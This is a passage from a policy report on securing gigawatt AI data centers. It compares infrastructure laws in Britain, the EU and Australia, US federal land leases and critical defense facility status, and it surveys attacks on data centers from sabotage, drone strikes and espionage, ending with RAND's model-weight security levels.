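| What the owner must do | Register, manage risks, report incidents, warn customers | Manage cyber and related physical risks, report incidents | Register, keep a risk management program, report incidents |
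| What the state must do | Regulate through Ofcom; the support promised in 2024 is policy, not a legal duty | Respond to incident reports and support identified critical organizations | Oversee the duties; it may intervene but does not have to |
| Guards or police for the site | None | None | None |

The three systems would differ widely in how they treat a campus that only trains its owner's models. Britain would regulate it because of its size. The European directives might exclude it as an in-house site, and Australia probably would too, because the campus has no hospitals, banks or government offices as customers. A customer test is better than a size threshold at finding sites whose failure would hurt the public, but worse at catching a training site that a foreign spy would want to enter.

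None of the three systems gives a site its own police or guards. Britain has an armed police force for civil nuclear sites, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, but it operates under separate legislation. Designating data centers as critical national infrastructure did not extend the force's protection to them.

### Evidence of results

No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether data centers in any of these places became more secure after designation. Britain cannot test its new rules because operators do not have to follow them yet. European Union member states have been slow to write NIS2 into national law. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission issued formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for failing to report that they had finished. The Commission's first full review of the directive is due in October 2027.

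The best evidence comes from Britain's 2018 regulations for other industries. The government reviewed them in 2020 and found that they were raising security standards, but unevenly across sectors. It reviewed them again in 2022 and said they were vital but needed updating.

Reporting was a weakness. Across all the industries covered, regulators received only 13 incident reports in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, and they learned of some serious incidents from the press. One reason is that companies had to report an attack only if it significantly disrupted the service, so they often did not have to report an intruder who quietly copied data or waited inside the network. The new bill lowers that threshold, which matters at an AI campus because an intruder could steal model weights without interrupting the service.

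## AI campuses on federal land and critical defense facility status

Britain, the European Union and Australia regulate data centers that companies build on their own land. The United States can also act as a landlord, because it owns large nuclear sites and military bases. Since January 2025, two presidents have offered parts of them to AI companies. President Trump has separately told the Secretary of Energy to start designating some AI data centers as critical defense facilities, a status that comes from a 2015 law on electricity supply.

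### The security conditions in Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for "frontier" AI data centers. A data center counted as frontier if a company could use it to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best models of its time. The American Public Power Association described the planned centers as gigawatt-scale. The target for full operation was the end of 2027.

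The order's definition of security measures covered threats to a data center's operation, threats to the integrity of what it stores, and unauthorized access. These correspond closely to loss of service, sabotage and theft. Bidders would have to submit a security plan, including rules for letting people and materials onto the site, and officials would consider proposed security when choosing winners. The lease would then require the tenant to:

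- follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would protect model weights as well as equipment
- report who was investing in the project, and limit the role of anyone the government considered a security risk
- work with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to assess the dangers of models developed or run at the site
- give the government access to models developed there for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates

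The Department of Defense also had a year to write stricter rules for protecting computing hardware on its land, with penalties for breaking them. The Department of Energy would impose much the same rules at its sites, as far as the law allowed.

Under Biden's order, tenants would have paid all the costs, including market rent for the land and the government's environmental reviews, and the government did not offer them guards. But the leases could have bound some gigawatt campuses to a federal security standard, which membership of the information technology sector does not do. It is unknown how strict that standard would have been, because the order left the choice of standards to the Commerce Department and other agencies and let the two secretaries omit lease terms that conflicted with national security or the public interest.

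### How Order 14318 removed the conditions

The Trump administration kept the plan to use federal land and, at first, roughly the same timetable. On April 3, 2025, the Department of Energy named 16 of its sites as possible locations (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025) and asked companies how they would develop them. The department wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and the first data centers to open by the end of 2027, according to its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*.

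On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*. Most of the order is about building nuclear reactors on military bases and Energy Department land, but section 4(a) starts the process of designating AI data centers as critical defense facilities.

On July 23, almost six months before the stricter hardware rules were due, Trump revoked Order 14141 through Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order is meant to speed up data center construction through financial support, shorter environmental reviews and access to federal land. It directs the Departments of Energy and the Interior to offer sites but sets no security conditions for the tenants. Only leases on military bases are "subject to security and force protection considerations".

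The revocation ended the president's instruction to put security terms in leases, but agencies can still include them. Their power to lease land comes from acts of Congress, and as landlords they can refuse a tenant who won't accept a security standard. The government therefore has leverage over a company that wants to build at Savannah River. It lacks this leverage over Amazon at New Carlisle, where a binding standard would probably need new legislation.

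### The four sites in December 2026

On July 24, 2025, the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14318, the Department of Energy chose four of the 16 sites for private development. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) suggested that the department might choose partners by the end of that year. Two of the sites now have a developer, though neither had a final lease when the department announced its choice of developer.

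| Site | Land | Developer | Planned size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy for power | 1.8 GW | Final terms under negotiation (summer 2026) |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres offered in 10 tracts | Amentum and partners | 1 GW | Chosen to negotiate a lease (July 2026) |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres offered in two parcels | None | None | Department turning down proposals for now (August 2026) |
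| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres offered | None announced | None announced | A bidder awaiting approval (February 2026) |

The largest project is at Paducah, where a plant enriched uranium until 2013. On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* put the private investment at more than $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment firm, would lease the land and run the campus. NextEra Energy, a power company, would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas-fired plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* reports that more than 1.2 gigawatts would be available for computing, which is more than any American campus has today.

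The campus had no announced users in July, and Brookfield was still talking to possible customers, its spokesperson said in WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). About 70 percent of the money would go to chips and other equipment inside the buildings. Until Brookfield finds customers, nobody can say whether the site will train models or serve them, or whose model weights it will hold.

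The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is the landlord at Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for those weapons. On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease. The project would have a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. The agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) states that the selection is not a final award. Amentum has no record as an AI developer, but its computing partner, DC BLOX, has 23 data centers operating or in development across the Southeast.

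The Oak Ridge plan has stalled. The Department of Energy had expected to tell bidders the outcome in the first half of 2026, according to *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, 2025). It received proposals but is declining them for now, a department spokesman said in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds). The department has not ruled out using Oak Ridge later, but it is concentrating on leases for Paducah and Portsmouth. Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio, was not one of the original four sites but got its own data center project in March 2026.

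The builder Clayco (2026) announced in February that it had joined a group proposing a nuclear-powered AI campus in Idaho. The proposal still needed the department's approval, and the department appears not to have named a developer since. Erblat and Merzbach (2026) reported in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* that in December the department picked those three states, but not Idaho, as possible hosts for a separate program of nuclear campuses.

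The original timetable has slipped badly. The department now expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, and the companies expect the campus to reach full size in 2032. Amazon took only 16 months to go from clearing land at New Carlisle to running its first buildings. So for the next few years, most of the country's gigawatt AI campuses will probably be on private land, and any protection that depends on a federal lease won't cover them.

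### Who has to secure the leased land

The Energy Department's published project descriptions assign nearly every task to the tenant. Companies at Savannah River will be responsible for building, operating and eventually removing the data centers, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The agency's official synopsis also lists designing, financing and maintaining them. The land comes "as-is/where-is", according to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a summary for bidders. Tenants at Idaho and Oak Ridge would have had the same basic duties, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

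None of these descriptions includes government guards for the tenant. The most natural reading is that a company running a data center on federal land will secure it much as it would on private land, with its own fences, cameras and contract guards.

Security also seems to have mattered less in choosing the tenants than Biden intended. NNSA announced that it would judge bids on technological readiness, financial strength and plans for getting permits. It did not list security, which Order 14141 had made a criterion. NNSA may still consider security before it signs any agreement, since its agreement with Amentum has to pass safety and security evaluations.

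The leases will settle the most important questions, but in late August 2026 the department was still working to complete and sign those for Portsmouth and Paducah. A useful lease would state who patrols the fence, whether the department's guards may enter the leased land, who takes command during an attack, and who pays for the extra work. It could also set a standard for protecting model weights. If the lease doesn't cover these points, the tenant and the department could face the same confusion during an attack as Paul Goldenberg described between data center operators and local police.

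A tenant would benefit most if its buildings were inside a perimeter that the department already guards, but the department has not said whether they will be. There are two reasons to expect the Paducah campus to be outside. First, the department offered the land partly under the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law that lets it lease property it no longer needs at sites that are closing or changing purpose, and it has little reason to keep guarding such land closely. Second, the project would employ about 8,000 construction workers. Checking them all at a guarded gate every day would slow the work, and lighter checks would weaken security for everything else inside.

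A tenant's power supply raises the same questions. NextEra would build its power plants "at or near" the Paducah campus, so some could be on private land. Even if Brookfield's lease required good security at the data center, it might not bind NextEra, which would own the power plants.

### Trespass law, spare land and nearby guards

Federal land brings some protection of its own. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Department of Energy can ban unauthorized entry to its property, and someone who deliberately enters a fenced area despite the ban can go to prison for up to a year. The ban could be useful against protesters, copper cable thieves and people who want to fly a drone from inside the fence. It adds less against a serious saboteur, who already risks a much longer sentence for the damage. The department would have to decide whether to apply the ban to land it has leased to a private company.

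The federal parcels are not especially large, which matters because spare land around a campus can keep strangers at a distance and give guards more time to react. The Paducah campus would occupy about 785 acres, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026), or a square about 1.1 miles on each side. New Carlisle has 1,200 acres and Abilene just over a thousand, though each has less planned or existing computing power per acre. The ten tracts at Savannah River average 310 acres. At Oak Ridge, 83 of the 150 acres in the larger parcel belong to a national historical park.

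The rest of a federal site may act as a buffer. The government owns roughly 3,550 acres at Paducah, more than four times the area of the planned campus. This land will help only if the department keeps it empty and controls access to it, but the department's stated aim is to return its former nuclear sites to productive use. If other tenants move onto the surrounding land, an attacker could approach through their parcels as easily as through private farmland.

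The guards at a nuclear site may be a data center's most valuable nearby protection, since they are armed and trained for attacks that would overwhelm a small sheriff's office. But their job is to protect nuclear material and other government property. If they would leave their posts to defend a data center, an attacker could strike it to draw them away. NNSA would have to hire more guards, or plan in advance which ones could leave, before Amentum could count on them.

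Nuclear sites also carry dangers that an ordinary industrial park does not. An accident with radioactive or toxic material could force a data center's staff to evacuate. At Paducah, the Department of Energy expects the cleanup of the old plant to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. A data center tenant can also create risks for the department by bringing in thousands of workers and truckloads of equipment. Executive Order 14141 addressed this risk by directing officials to prefer sites where a data center would not compromise another national security interest.

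### Leases on military bases

The Army and the Air Force can also provide land. Order 14318 directs the Secretary of Defense to identify suitable sites on military bases when he considers it necessary or desirable, and to lease them through competition. The leases must support the military's energy, workforce or mission needs. They rely on an older law that lets the armed services rent out land they own, so a private company can run a data center on a base.

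A data center deep inside a base gains much more security from its location than one at the edge with a separate public entrance, because visitors have to pass through the base's own gate first. Commanders have good reasons to prefer the edge, where builders and delivery drivers don't have to cross the base. "Force protection" is the military's term for keeping its own people, equipment and facilities safe, so the security clause in Order 14318 may do more to protect the base from risks created by the data center than to protect the data center from attackers.

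### Why Order 14318 did not turn data centers into military installations

Order 14318 names military installations as places where the Secretary of Defense may lease land. It does not class data centers as military installations, although a claim that it does has spread online. A data center that rents part of an Air Force base is on a military installation, but one built on private land in Texas or Indiana has the same legal status as before the order. A data center can also become a "Qualifying Project" under the order by protecting national security, which gives it access to financial support and faster permits but not military protection.

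People probably confuse Energy Department sites with military bases partly because Order 14299 uses the phrase "critical defense facilities", which sounds military although the Secretary of Energy makes the designation. The department's former weapons sites are also easy to mistake for bases. *Trump Calls for Rapid Expansion of AI Data Centers*, a Substack article by tdefender, suggests that building on Energy Department land could get around local opposition because military bases have been exempt from many environmental rules. Paducah and Savannah River are not military bases, and their developers still need environmental and other approvals.

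Trade journalists also use "designation" loosely. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* says data centers have a designation as strategic infrastructure, which brings faster permits and access to federal land. This describes the administration's attitude fairly, but strategic infrastructure is not a legal status. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that H.R. 5927, the bill on power for AI projects, uses the term "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure." That term likewise will have no legal effect unless Congress passes the bill.

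### How a site becomes a critical defense facility

Congress created the status of critical defense facility in December 2015, when it added section 215A to the Federal Power Act. The section requires the Secretary of Energy to designate facilities that are critical to the defense of the United States and vulnerable to a disruption of electricity from an external provider. The Secretary consults other agencies and the owners of the infrastructure involved, and can revise the list. Sites in Alaska and Hawaii are not eligible.

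The first test is quite different from the definition of critical infrastructure. A campus that runs AI models for hospitals and banks might be vital to the public but fail the test because it does nothing for defense. A training campus might pass if the armed forces depended on the model it was developing, even if losing the campus would affect few other people. The status could therefore suit some campuses that have only a weak claim to be critical infrastructure.

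The second test matters because many AI companies are building their own power plants. A campus that used only electricity from its own generators would have no external provider and could not qualify, however important its work. Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026, so it would have qualified then only if some other company counted as its external provider. New Carlisle, which runs on the public grid, would pass this test.

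In section 4(a) of Order 14299, Trump told the Secretary to "initiate the process" of designating, "where appropriate", AI data centers that are located at Energy Department facilities or "operated in coordination with" them. The Secretary may designate only part of a data center, which would make sense if one building did defense work and the others served ordinary customers. Trump set no deadline and did not designate any site himself.

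Even without this order, the Secretary could use section 215A to designate a campus on private land with no connection to an Energy Department site, as long as it passed both tests.

### The power lines behind the facility

If a campus is designated a critical defense facility, the power plants, substations and lines that serve it become "defense critical electric infrastructure", unless the campus's owner or operator owns or operates them.

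The exception could apply to only one of the two projects that have developers. At Paducah, NextEra would own the power plants and Brookfield the data center, so NextEra's equipment could fit the definition. If Amentum's group owned both the data center and the generators at Savannah River, the generators would fall outside it. Order 14299 declares that all electrical infrastructure needed to run the designated data centers will meet the definition, as ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025) noted. But the declaration applies only as far as existing law allows, and a president cannot widen a definition that Congress wrote.

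When there is no emergency, the Energy Department's program for defense critical electric infrastructure consists mostly of analysis and meetings. DeCesaro and Zetterberg (2020) explained the intended process to an advisory committee in *Defense Critical Electric Infrastructure*. Officials would decide how much risk of a power failure was acceptable, rate each facility against that limit, and then work with utilities and others on improvements. The president's fiscal year 2021 budget requested $1.65 million for the program, too little to buy much equipment for even one site.

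The Department of Energy has once used the status to impose a rule on utilities. In December 2020 it barred utilities that serve critical defense facilities from buying certain Chinese grid equipment, out of concern about sabotage. It later withdrew the rule in *Revocation of Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities*. A similar rule could protect an AI campus from tampered grid equipment, though the utility rather than the campus would have to obey it.

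### What the Secretary can order in an emergency

The strongest powers in section 215A begin when the president declares a grid security emergency in writing. Suppose saboteurs destroy a substation that supplies a designated campus. The process would work as follows:

1. The president determines that the attack has significantly harmed the reliability of the electricity supply, or is about to, and informs Congress.
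2. The Secretary of Energy consults the grid authorities and other agencies if there is time, then issues an order. He needs no hearing or advance notice.
3. The order can apply to the organizations that oversee grid reliability and to any owner, operator or user of the infrastructure. The Secretary might tell a utility to repair the line to the campus first, or tell a power company to keep a plant running.
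4. The order expires after 15 days at most. The Secretary can renew it for another 15 days each time the president confirms in writing that the need continues.

A company that breaks a reliability rule because it is obeying the Secretary's order does not violate the Federal Power Act. Federal agencies must also try to give key staff temporary access to classified information about the emergency and to speed up their security clearances. This access would be limited to threats to the grid, but it could help an AI campus's security team if the order applied to the campus as a user of the infrastructure.

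An order could also hurt an AI company, because it can apply to electricity users and the Secretary could tell a gigawatt campus to shut down to let the grid recover. He might well do so if the campus was training a new model while nearby hospitals were losing power. A designation gives him a reason to protect the campus's power supply but doesn't oblige him to put the campus first.

In May 2026, the Secretary used a different emergency authority to let PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, make data centers start their backup generators as a last resort to avoid blackouts. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* traces this order to section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. That section covers ordinary shortages of power and fuel, and section 215A adds to it, according to the Department of Energy's *Grid Security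 Emergency Orders*. In a shortage, officials may therefore treat a large data center mainly as a source of spare power for others.

### The campus pays

When the Secretary orders emergency measures for defense critical electric infrastructure, Congress requires the owners or operators of the critical defense facilities that rely on it, rather than the public, to "bear the full incremental costs". For emergency measures on the wider grid, federal energy regulators can instead let companies recover reasonable costs they cannot otherwise recoup.

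In a hypothetical case, the Secretary orders a power company to supply a campus with one gigawatt from a standby plant for 15 days, and each megawatt-hour costs $50 more than usual. The campus uses 360,000 megawatt-hours in that time, so its owner or operator pays an extra $18 million. This is less than half of what Anthropic pays per day for computing at the two Colossus sites. For a working campus, the extra charge would be well worth paying if it prevented even one day of lost service.

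On a shared campus, the company billed for protection may not be the one that benefits most. At Paducah, Brookfield would be billed as the operator, though the AI developer renting the computers might lose more in an outage. The two companies could divide the cost in their contract. Either way, taxpayers contribute little, so the law offers AI companies priority at their own expense rather than a subsidy.

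### Protection for the power supply, not for the gates

Section 215A does not cover guards, fences or access to buildings. Even its provision on physical attacks applies only to attacks on electrical infrastructure. The table shows what the section could do for a designated campus with an outside power supplier if the president declares an emergency.

| Event | Could the Secretary issue an order under section 215A? |
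|---|---|
| Saboteurs destroy the substation serving the campus | Yes, if reliability suffers significantly |
| Hackers disable the utility's control system | Yes, if reliability suffers significantly |
| A solar storm disrupts the equipment that controls the grid | Yes, if reliability suffers significantly |
| An ice storm brings down the power lines | No, but section 202(c) might apply |
| Saboteurs blow up the gas pipeline to the power plant | Probably not, but section 202(c) might apply |
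| An armed intruder wrecks the cooling plant | No |
| A thief copies the model weights | No |

Critical defense facility status is therefore relevant to loss of service and to sabotage, mainly when an attack leaves enough working power plants and lines for officials to redirect electricity. If attackers destroy a large transformer and the only spare is months away, a government order cannot replace it.

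A gigawatt campus is also unusually hard to help this way because it needs far more electricity than a typical military base. A utility may be able to keep a base running by cutting off a few neighborhoods, but keeping the whole campus at full power during a regional emergency could mean blacking out a city. The Secretary would more likely reserve enough power for the part of the campus that does defense work, which is another reason to designate only that part.

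### No publicly known AI designation

By early December 2026, more than 18 months after Order 14299, the Department of Energy appears not to have announced that it had designated any AI data center as a critical defense facility. It could have designated one secretly, since section 215A does not require the Secretary to publish the list. But the owner would probably know, because the law requires the Secretary to consult owners where appropriate and requires owners to pay for emergency measures.

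The delay has an innocent explanation at the sites where the department is the landlord. Paducah and Savannah River do not yet have data centers that could lose power, and Paducah has no announced user whose work might be critical to defense. The Secretary will find it easier to judge these projects once the developers have signed customers and decided who will own the power plants.

The better candidates for critical defense facility status at present are campuses on private land that already run AI models for the armed forces. To decide whether to designate one, the Secretary would need to know which buildings do the defense work, whether other sites could do it instead, and how long backup power would last. The companies have most of this information, and they have a reason to provide it if they expect emergency help with their power supply to be worth more than it costs them.

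## Attacks that a private owner cannot stop alone

Critical defense facility status would help a campus keep its electricity supply, but the owner would still be responsible for handling other attacks. The third premise of the argument for state protection is that owners cannot or will not deal with such attacks themselves. Whether that is true depends largely on who is attacking.

A lone attacker may have a car, a gun and a homemade bomb. An organized group can scout a site, divide the work and strike two places at once. Spies and insiders have access that looks legitimate, and armed forces have weapons that no guard force can match.

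### Lone attackers

The best documented recent attack in the United States was on a data center's power supply. Prosecutors allege that on June 21, 2026, a 23-year-old man broke into a substation in Mesa, Arizona, with a homemade bomb and caused an explosion and fire. The substation serves data centers in a nearby technology park. The man was burned and called 911, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports $148,000 in damage and a trial starting March 10, 2027. Neither report mentions an outage at a data center. The substation belongs to a utility, so the data centers' guards had no authority there.

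In 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who allegedly planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia and "kill off about 70% of the internet". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Man Arrested After Failed AWS Bomb Plot*, the case began when someone reported his posts on a militia forum. An informant then introduced him to an undercover agent, who supplied fake explosives. A private company could have passed on the tip but not run the undercover operation.

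Two attacks in April 2026 targeted people. On April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). Four days later, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then went to the company's headquarters with kerosene. Police arrested him outside the offices, and nobody was hurt, according to Gold's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s house charged with attempted murder* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no link between the attackers and no organization behind either attack, according to a Brazilian report on its study, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?*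 (2026).

These cases fit a warning in the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* that attackers may turn to substations, contractors and local officials as the main sites become better guarded. The warning is based on theoretical analysis, and nobody has shown that the Mesa suspect chose a substation because the data centers were too well protected. Still, an owner can make its own buildings safe from a lone attacker without making the people and equipment around them any safer.

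The number of dangerous people is probably small. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a study of online opposition to data centers, found that only a fraction of it consisted of explicit and credible threats. Most opponents worry about electricity bills and water, and object lawfully.

### Organized groups

No organized group is publicly known to have carried out a major attack on an American data center. The American Security Project writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment, but it relies on a press report and gives no place or date. SOFX, a military news site, cites a warning from an intelligence center in Northern Virginia that anti-government extremists had done "pre-operational planning" against data centers, which usually means scouting or similar preparation. The warning, as quoted, does not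 identify a site.

An alleged plot against another target gives a better idea of how such a group might be armed and organized. In July 2026, a federal grand jury indicted eight people over an alleged plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House in June. KESQ's *Calimesa man among eight Federally indicted in alleged plot* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the group gathered guns, explosives and drones, trained together and assigned roles. Data centers were among the group's grievances, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads*. Eight people with rifles and explosives could overwhelm an ordinary night shift of guards. Law enforcement again intervened before the attack.

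Europe has more experience of organized sabotage. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes how an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at Meudon, France, in November 2025. In January 2026, saboteurs damaged power cables in Berlin and blacked out 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, claimed responsibility and cited AI's demand for power as one reason. The group also attacked Tesla's factory near Berlin in 2024, which stopped production for several days and cost the company several hundred million euros by its own estimate. Lubrano sees scattered cells choosing similar targets, with little sign of a coordinated campaign.

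The owner of a gigawatt campus could afford a much stronger guard force than these groups have faced, so cost is a poor reason for having too few guards. Hiring 300 guards at a full cost of $150,000 each per year would put dozens on every shift. The annual total would be $45 million, slightly more than Anthropic pays for one day of computing at the two Colossus sites and about 0.1 percent of the cost of New Carlisle.

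More guards would help less if someone cut a power line ten miles away. Private guards generally have no authority over public roads or a utility's land, and they cannot tap a suspect's phone or search a house. An owner can reduce the damage with backup power and a second supply route. Lubrano also recommends redundancy so that no single failure stops everything.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

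Armed forces carried out the worst physical attacks on data centers in 2026. The United States and Israel began an offensive against Iran on February 28. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

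Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers that are meant to fail independently. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. It cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. Banks and payment services had outages, according to Kahn (2026).

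Iran's Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to establish what part such data centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence activities, Kahn reports. On March 31, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American technology companies as targets, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and accused them of helping to carry out assassinations in Iran, according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026). w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that in April, Iran specifically threatened to attack Stargate UAE, the gigawatt AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, if the United States struck Iranian power plants.

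Bahrain had a second disruption in March, and damage to another zone in April took the whole region offline, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). After the first strike, Amazon had begun advising customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did so in time.

On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In July, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with missiles, but Amazon's status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran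 targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

Amazon's design protected customers from a fire or power failure in one zone, but gave them much less protection from an enemy that could hit several zones in the same region within weeks. The Emirates are now considering whether to disperse the buildings of a major AI project and put some underground or behind blast-resistant walls, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A private company could pay for these measures, at least at a new site, but it could not shoot down the drones or negotiate with Iran.

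### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Early on October 8, 2026, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, a town in Russia's Ryazan region. Yandex, the country's main search company, suspended operations there. The site held two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company had used to train its YandexGPT language model, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack*.

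The data center may not have been the intended target. It stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether Ukraine was aiming at the plant, the data center or both. Later strikes on other data centers make it less likely that this one was hit only by accident. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that drones hit Yandex sites in Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11, stopping the Vladimir site completely, then hit data centers of Sberbank on October 14 and the internet company VK on October 18.

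Damage to three sites in four days disrupted Yandex's payment, taxi, food delivery and music services, as well as supermarkets and online shops that relied on its cloud. The company had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). It also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months.

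Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of the affected cloud customers' data. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that the other 2.84 percent cannot be recovered because the equipment was damaged and no backup existed. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost no data. The supercomputers also survived. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* reports that Yandex moved them to other sites and that the government helped it find additional space.

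Yandex could not stop the drones, but the reserve sites it already had greatly reduced the harm. Amazon's customers in Bahrain also got through the disruption if they moved their workloads or had copies elsewhere. Private companies can take these measures themselves, but doing so would be harder for a gigawatt AI campus, whose operator may not find a million spare chips elsewhere.

### How much of this applies to the United States

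Paul Goldenberg, writing in Police1, cautions that circumstances in Russia and Ukraine are very different from those in the United States. Bahrain and the Emirates lie across the Gulf from Iran, and Sasovo is within range of drones launched from Ukraine. New Carlisle, Indiana, is thousands of miles from any hostile army, and the prospect of war with the United States is a strong deterrent to any government considering a missile attack there. The Gulf and Russian strikes therefore show that no owner can stop an armed force, but they are weak evidence of how likely such an attack is at an American campus.

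Distance offers less protection against small drones, because their operators may already be in the country. The group accused of planning the White House attack had allegedly acquired some. Drones are also the clearest case of the law limiting how owners can defend themselves. Federal law generally treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots one down may be committing a crime. Jamming its radio signal may also be a crime. Even a campus with a large security budget could therefore have to call the police about a suspicious drone instead of stopping it. Police1 notes that local officers face legal limits too.

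### Spies and insiders

A technician with site access, an engineer with system credentials or a remote hacker might try to steal model weights. A foreign intelligence service can use all three together.

Companies can handle much of the defense against insiders through ordinary management. No federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centers, according to the American Security Project, but a company can still check its own staff, give fewer people access and require two people to approve any copying of the model weights. It cannot see the government's secret files, however, so if an intelligence agency knows that a job applicant has met a foreign spy, an ordinary background check will not reveal it.

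The equipment is also a risk. The American Security Project notes that American technology companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and, more recently, cooling technology from China, and a supplier could hide a surveillance device in any of them. An owner can inspect what it buys, but inspections work better if someone tells the owner what to look for.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, has shown how long a skilled intruder can go unnoticed. It broke into American energy, water, transport and communications networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them during a conflict over Taiwan. The US government found in 2024 that China had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years, and the FBI identified about 200 affected organizations. One was a small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed for ten months.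 The intrusions show that the Chinese government has the patience for an attack on a data center, though, as Goldenberg rightly points out, they are not evidence of an attack on any particular one.

### RAND's five security levels

People who work on AI security usually rate how well a company protects its model weights on a scale from one to five. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organization RAND by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. The study identifies 38 ways to steal or misuse weights and defines each level by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

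| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

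The last step is by far the largest. The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold, and the attacker can also draw on years of secret research and existing access to other companies' systems. An AI developer could easily outspend a criminal gang at level three. It could also match the budget of a billion-dollar operation, but it could not find out through spending alone which of its suppliers a foreign agency has already penetrated.

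The scale measures protection against theft by any route, so a remote site with excellent guards but poor passwords might reach only level one.

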